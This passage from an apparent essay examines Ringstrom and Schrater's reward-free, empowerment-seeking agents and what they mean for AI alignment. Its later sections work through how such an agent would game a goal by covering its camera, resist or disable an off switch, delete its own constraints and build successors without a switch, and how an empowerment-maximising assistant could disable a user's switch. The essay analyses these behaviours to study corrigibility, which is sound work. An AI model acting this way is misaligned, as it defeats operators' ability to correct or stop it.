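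The match breaks down when outcomes are uncertain. The thirsty agent's journey of either four or eight steps also has an expected cost of 12, although it kills the agent half the time. In the burning building, the agent might never reach the exit by either route. Unless the designer assigns the fire a finite cost, both routes have infinite expected cost and the agent cannot choose between them.

The successor representation lets reward-based methods reuse earlier calculations when rewards change. If a matrix S holds a policy's discounted visit counts, the policy's values are v = Sr for any list of rewards r. If the reward at the exit rises from 1 to 5, one multiplication gives the new values. But each entry in S still mixes probability with time. With a discount of 0.9 and an agent that stays at the exit once it arrives, the long route gives the exit an entry of 7.695. We can't tell from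 that number how likely the agent is to arrive, or when.

Ringstrom and Schrater's argument about splitting value functions concerns problems on the scale of the video game *The Legend of Zelda*. They know of no way to solve such a problem by adding up local value functions, although they note that costs and path lengths do add up and that narrower decompositions exist. For example, if an agent has to escape two burning buildings in a row and only the second exit earns a reward, the value with a discount of 0.9 is 0.95² × 0.9⁴, or about 0.592. Each building alone has a value of 0.7695, so adding the two gives 1.539, which is far too high.

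Multiplying them still gives the right answer because each option can succeed in only one place. Option kernels extend this shortcut to options with several endings by tracking each one. Ringstrom and Schrater have thus found a way to break down the value function of a sparse reward, though they present it as an alternative to reward. They haven't shown that it can handle a game like Zelda, since their demonstrations are small grid-worlds.

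Researchers who keep reward also want this kind of reuse. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) lists the ability to acquire skills without the task reward that later makes them useful among the capabilities a continually learning agent should have. An agent could build its option kernels this way and use rewards only to choose among them. Ringstrom and Schrater note that their kernels allow a designer to weight tasks by importance.

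It is harder to say whether an agent trained on reward would discover such structure by itself. Ringstrom and Schrater doubt that current deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks with reward, will find their factorisations, but they concede that reward could in principle encourage something similar. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* leaves open the related question of whether reward can produce the right kind of cognition as well as the right behaviour.

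AlphaZero is evidence for the reward hypothesis. By maximising wins, it discovered new opening sequences and learned to balance influence against territory, which earlier researchers had not formalised satisfactorily. But Go has fixed and simple rules, and AlphaZero's designers built in a tree search, so it did not have to develop planning from scratch. Language-model agents, which developers train partly by reinforcement learning, now complete long software tasks without anyone building option kernels into them. However, these models first learn from vast amounts of human text, which contains many worked-out plans, so reward alone does not explain their success. Their good performance also does not show whether a network represents goals, times and failures separately, as an option kernel does.

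### What explains value

Ringstrom's best reply to the rewriting of κ and valence as rewards is that the agent doesn't receive them. Silver and colleagues define a reward as a number that the environment emits at every step. They count everything outside the decision-maker as environment, including its body, so a hunger signal from the squirrel's stomach is a received reward. Ringstrom and Schrater answer that nothing in their equations is received, because the agent derives κ and empowerment from its own model by working out what it could do.

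This reply succeeds against the definition in *Reward is enough*, but not against the broader one that Bowling and colleagues use, which also counts a signal that the agent can compute from its own observations. By that definition, Ringstrom's agent has a reward that it calculates for itself. *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* applies the term "reward-free" to approaches that mainly use signals other than extrinsic rewards, and Ringstrom's agent fits that description. The disagreement is partly about whether "reward" means any number that an agent maximises or only one that comes from outside the agent.

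Ringstrom and Schrater have another reason to care about the source. They define an agent as a system that can interpret what something means for its own structure and act on that as a reason. A conventional agent may go to the lake because water earns 5 points, but the points don't explain why water matters. Ringstrom's agent goes because dehydration would leave it with fewer possible journeys. If it later gains an ability that depends on water, water becomes more valuable to it without anyone editing a reward function.

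A reward-based agent can explain some values in the same way. It may value a key, for example, because the key leads to food. Its explanations end at the reward, just as those of Ringstrom's agent end at empowerment. Empowerment explains why a thirsty agent should want water if control over the future matters, but not why control should matter. In the model, control matters because Ringstrom chose it as the objective.

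Empowerment is still a more general starting point than a list of rewards for water, keys and money, because one measure covers them all and changes with the agent's abilities. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, look to evolution for the origin of rewards. Evolution could equally explain a drive for control in living things, because animals that kept their options open may have left more descendants.

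## What does a reward-free, self-preserving agent mean for AI alignment?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want. Ringstrom has published little about it. In 2019, Ringstrom and Schrater mentioned "reward hacking", in which an agent finds a clever solution the engineer didn't want because the reward is a poor stand-in for the task. In 2025, they noted that safety researchers hope to extend verification, meaning proof that a system will satisfy its constraints, to entire world-models. They presented option kernels as a way to do this, citing the "guaranteed safe AI" programme of Dalrymple and colleagues. Ringstrom's seminar abstract for ShockLab repeats the point about verification but does not develop it. Most conclusions about alignment therefore have to come from his equations.

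### Checking a plan before the agent acts

Replacing a reward with a goal does not prevent hacking. Suppose a designer wants a robot to clean a floor and defines the goal as "the camera sees no dirt". Sweeping achieves this with probability 0.9, because some stains don't come off. Covering the camera with a cloth achieves it with probability 1. This plan has the higher κ, so the robot chooses it.

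The option kernel makes the trick easier to catch. It shows where each option ends, and this one ends at the linen cupboard. If the model also tracks dirt, it predicts no change to the floor. An inspector could also reject every plan with more than, say, a 1% chance of breaking a constraint. The honey badger's plan, which has a 70% chance of breaking one, would fail that test. The planner has no such limit built in, so a person has to choose one.

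The inspector also has to distinguish between kinds of failure, because not every failure breaks a constraint. Hitting a pedestrian and finding a bridge closed both count as failures for a van, and only the recorded end state distinguishes them. The record stops there, but the van at the closed bridge is still on the road. Unless the plan includes an option for this case, the calculated risk leaves out whatever the van does next.

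All these probabilities depend on the world-model, and chaining options together turns a small error in the model into a large one. Suppose a delivery robot has to cross twenty roads, and its model gives each crossing a 0.999 chance of being safe. The calculated chance that the whole trip is safe is then 0.999²⁰, or about 0.98. If the true chance for each crossing is 0.99, the true chance for the trip is only about 0.82.

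The constraints can also be incomplete. The constraint function f_c equals 1 wherever nobody has written a rule, so if the designer forgot about cyclists, a trip that injures one can still count as a success. The method needs discrete states and a search small enough to finish, which is already difficult in grid-worlds.

Language-model agents don't have a list of states to check. Ringstrom and Schrater suggest training neural networks to form world-models with the factorised structure of the goal kernel. This would give an inspector states to examine, but the inspector would still have to establish that a state labelled "cyclist" corresponds to cyclists.

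### Is the agent still a utility maximiser?

Some readers interested in AI safety think the agent in Ringstrom's 2022 paper disproves a common view in that field, that expected-utility maximisation is the limit of agency. On this view, the more capable and consistent an agent becomes, the more it acts as if it gave every outcome a number and chose the action with the highest average. These readers point to state-spaces with a ceiling, such as the purse of 999 coins.

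Others objected that reward and utility are different concepts. An agent receives rewards step by step and adds them up, while a utility can belong to an outcome as a whole. Building an agent without rewards therefore doesn't rule out that an ideal agent would maximise expected utility. The defenders replied that Ringstrom's criticism of value functions also applies to utility functions. They added that summing empowerment over a lifetime gives no meaningful amount of information, so no utility function could represent an agent that always seeks empowerment.

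The objection is the better argument, because a utility doesn't have to be a sum over time. For example, it can rise with each coin up to 999 and then stay flat. An agent that picks the plan with the highest expected final empowerment is already maximising expected utility, where the utility is the number of bits of empowerment it ends up with.

The defenders have a better case if they consider a whole life instead of a single plan. Ringstrom's agent looks only a limited number of options ahead, so it may take a plan that gains one bit now and miss a longer plan that would have gained three. Its life as a whole then does not maximise final empowerment, even though each choice does so within the agent's horizon.

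Even a reward-free agent's behaviour will fit some utility function. Hadi (2026), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, reports a remark by David Abel of Google DeepMind that every agent's behaviour is consistent with many reward functions, including a trivial one on which its goal was to do exactly what it did. A utility function can be constructed in the same way. But since this works for any behaviour, saying that an agent maximises some utility function doesn't help predict what it will do, which also weakens the claim that all advanced agents will become utility maximisers.

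The answer makes little difference to safety. One of the defenders conceded that agents which don't maximise utility may still converge on instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, that help with almost any other goal. Ringstrom's agent would seek these things even without another goal. In the 2022 abstract, Ringstrom writes that the agent "will seek freedom". A chess program might seek more computing power to win games, but Ringstrom's agent would seek it for the control it brings.

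### The off switch

The following example applies the valence formula to an off switch and does not come from Ringstrom. Suppose an agent can complete four different journeys, which gives it 2 bits of empowerment, and an operator is walking over to switch it off for good. Being off, like death, is an absorbing state worth 0 bits. In the last three rows of the table, the plan ends after the restart.

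| Plan | Expected final empowerment | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the shutdown | 0 | −2 |
| Disable the switch, certain to work | 2 | 0 |
| Disable the switch, 10% likely to work | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | −1.8 |
| Allow a shutdown with a 90% chance of restart | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | −0.2 |
| Allow a shutdown with a certain restart | 2 | 0 |
| Allow a shutdown for an upgrade to eight journeys | 3 | +1 |

The agent resists a permanent shutdown even when resistance will probably fail, because resisting has a valence of −1.8, compared with −2 for accepting the shutdown. It also prefers to disable the switch in advance if it predicts a 5% chance that someone will switch it off during its next plan, because leaving the switch alone has a valence of −0.1. It doesn't object to a pause if a restart is certain, and it would choose the upgrade over disabling the switch.

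An agent whose model contains no off switch would not resist being switched off, because it could not predict the loss. But an inspector can't prove that the agent won't tamper with the switch unless the model includes it. Ringstrom and Schrater's planner creates an option for every action that changes another state-space. So if the agent can reach and disable the switch, adding the switch to the model also gives the agent a ready-made policy for disabling it.

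The designer can try to protect the switch with a constraint that sets f_c to 0 for every action that damages it, so that the planner discards the option as impossible. The constraint also has to cover other actions the agent could take, such as locking the door, hiding a fault so that the operator sees no reason to intervene, persuading someone else to cut the wire, or building a second machine that has no switch. It may also have to cover doing nothing, for example when the switch is rusting and only the agent knows.

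The designer has to exclude plans that might count as interference before the agent compares valences, rather than count interference as one more risk. In the honey badger's search, any probability of breaking a constraint stays frozen at the point where the violation happens. If the agent scores such an ending like death, at 0 bits, a scheme with a 30% chance of counting as interference has a valence of 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6, which is still much better than −2.

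The agent may also be able to change the constraint itself. If the rule leaves it with four journeys and deleting the rule would allow eight, deletion has a valence of +1. A rule the agent can edit is then an obstacle it can remove, like a locked door whose key it can fetch.

Some reward maximisers protect their reward functions from change. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes simulations of an agent that builds petrol or electric cars and has separate reward functions for before and after someone presses a button. The agent avoids creating successors with materially different reward functions. If there is any chance that someone will press the button, it also protects the second function, even against physical processes that would corrupt it. It does so because it judges each change by its present reward function, which the changed agent would usually satisfy less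 well. Ringstrom's agent instead judges a change by how many outcomes it could then bring about, and an agent with fewer rules can often bring about more. Its constraints would therefore have to forbid it from editing them or building successors without them.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) propose shaping the agent's preferences instead, by training it to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Such an agent may prefer one ten-step life to another, but it has no preference between a ten-step life and a twenty-step one, so it has no reason to delay its shutdown. Valence does compare lives of different lengths, which is why staying on scores two bits higher than shutting down in the example.

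Adding this rule to Ringstrom's agent would require a new objective. Every life that ends in shutdown finishes with 0 bits of empowerment, so the agent could not use valence to choose between two such lives of the same length. The designer would have to measure empowerment at some earlier moment or give the agent other goals. Thornley and colleagues train their agents with a specially designed reward, so their proposal does not support abandoning reward.

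### Increasing human empowerment

Another response is to have the AI increase people's control over the future instead of its own. The idea is older than Ringstrom's agent. In a talk announced by YHouse (2017), Christoph Salge described "coupled empowerment maximisation" in a human-AI system and used it to define the core duties of an artificial companion. In the discussion Hadi summarises, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik suggested that a caregiver is an agent trying to maximise someone else's empowerment over a long period. Parents keep a child alive and expand what the child will eventually be able to do.

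Advocates hope a reward-free design would let an AI help people without knowing their values. Money, health and knowledge are useful for most purposes, so an assistant could provide them without asking what people will use them for. The design would also avoid building today's values into a machine that may still be running after those values have changed.

The off switch is a problem for this proposal too. Suppose a woman with an AI assistant can bring about eight outcomes, one of which is switching the assistant off for good. She has 3 bits of empowerment. Without a working switch she would have seven outcomes, or about 2.8 bits, so the assistant keeps the switch working. But if she uses it, she will be left with the four outcomes she can bring about alone, or 2 bits. When she reaches for the switch, the assistant disables it, because that leaves her with about 2.8 bits instead of 2.

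Empowerment measures how many choices a person has, regardless of which one they want to make. An assistant that protects empowerment could therefore resist a man who wants to give away his savings, because money keeps his options open. It could make exceptions for such decisions, but it would then have to work out what people want, which the proposal was meant to avoid. With several people, it must also decide whose control counts. Giving one person the only key to a shared workshop may add one bit to her empowerment and take one bit from each of her three colleagues.

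### Care and correction

The 2025 paper on physical embodiment that likened the drive for empowerment to Nietzsche's will to power gives a more hopeful view of agents that seek their own control. It argues that a mortal, vulnerable agent in a large world faces dangers it can't foresee, so it needs good causal models of itself, its surroundings and other agents. On this account, the agent comes to see itself as part of the environment and recognises that its control is imperfect. As its sense of self expands, it can come to care for others.

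Ringstrom's valence function measures one agent's empowerment, so other people affect the result only by changing what that agent can do. If a bridge-keeper's help gives the agent an extra bit of empowerment, the agent has a reason to keep him healthy, but that reason disappears once a machine can open the bridge just as well. For the agent to care about the keeper himself, its objective would have to include his future as well as its own. Being mortal is not enough to make the agent care about him, and it also makes the agent resist being switched off.

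Abel's related work concerns whether an agent with a lot of control can still respond to correction. He defines plasticity as the influence of an agent's observations on its later actions, the reverse of empowerment. According to ART-AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment with David Abel*, an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. Operators are part of that environment, so an agent with no plasticity would ignore them.

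Abel proved that the sum of empowerment and plasticity cannot exceed a limit set by the number of possible actions and observations and the length of time considered. No agent can therefore maximise both. The two compete only near the limit, so an agent low in both can increase either without losing any of the other. In one of his small experiments, an agent chose between two gambling machines, and its plasticity fell as its choices became more random. When it chose entirely at random, it had no plasticity, because nothing it observed affected its actions.

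The theorem doesn't imply that a powerful agent must ignore its off switch. If the limit is ten bits, obeying a single yes-or-no stop signal uses at most one, which leaves room for nine bits of empowerment. High plasticity doesn't guarantee obedience either, since an agent may respond to the weather and ignore its operators. Abel also focuses on the influence an agent has under its present policy, whereas Ringstrom's formula measures the most influence it could have, so an agent that scores high on Ringstrom's measure may still choose to listen to its operators.

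Ringstrom's planner is hard to correct once it has started a plan. It fixes its list of options in advance, so a request to stop made partway through has an effect only if the current option's policy responds to it or the agent replans. Replanning alone would not make the agent comply, because it would still choose the plan with the highest valence.
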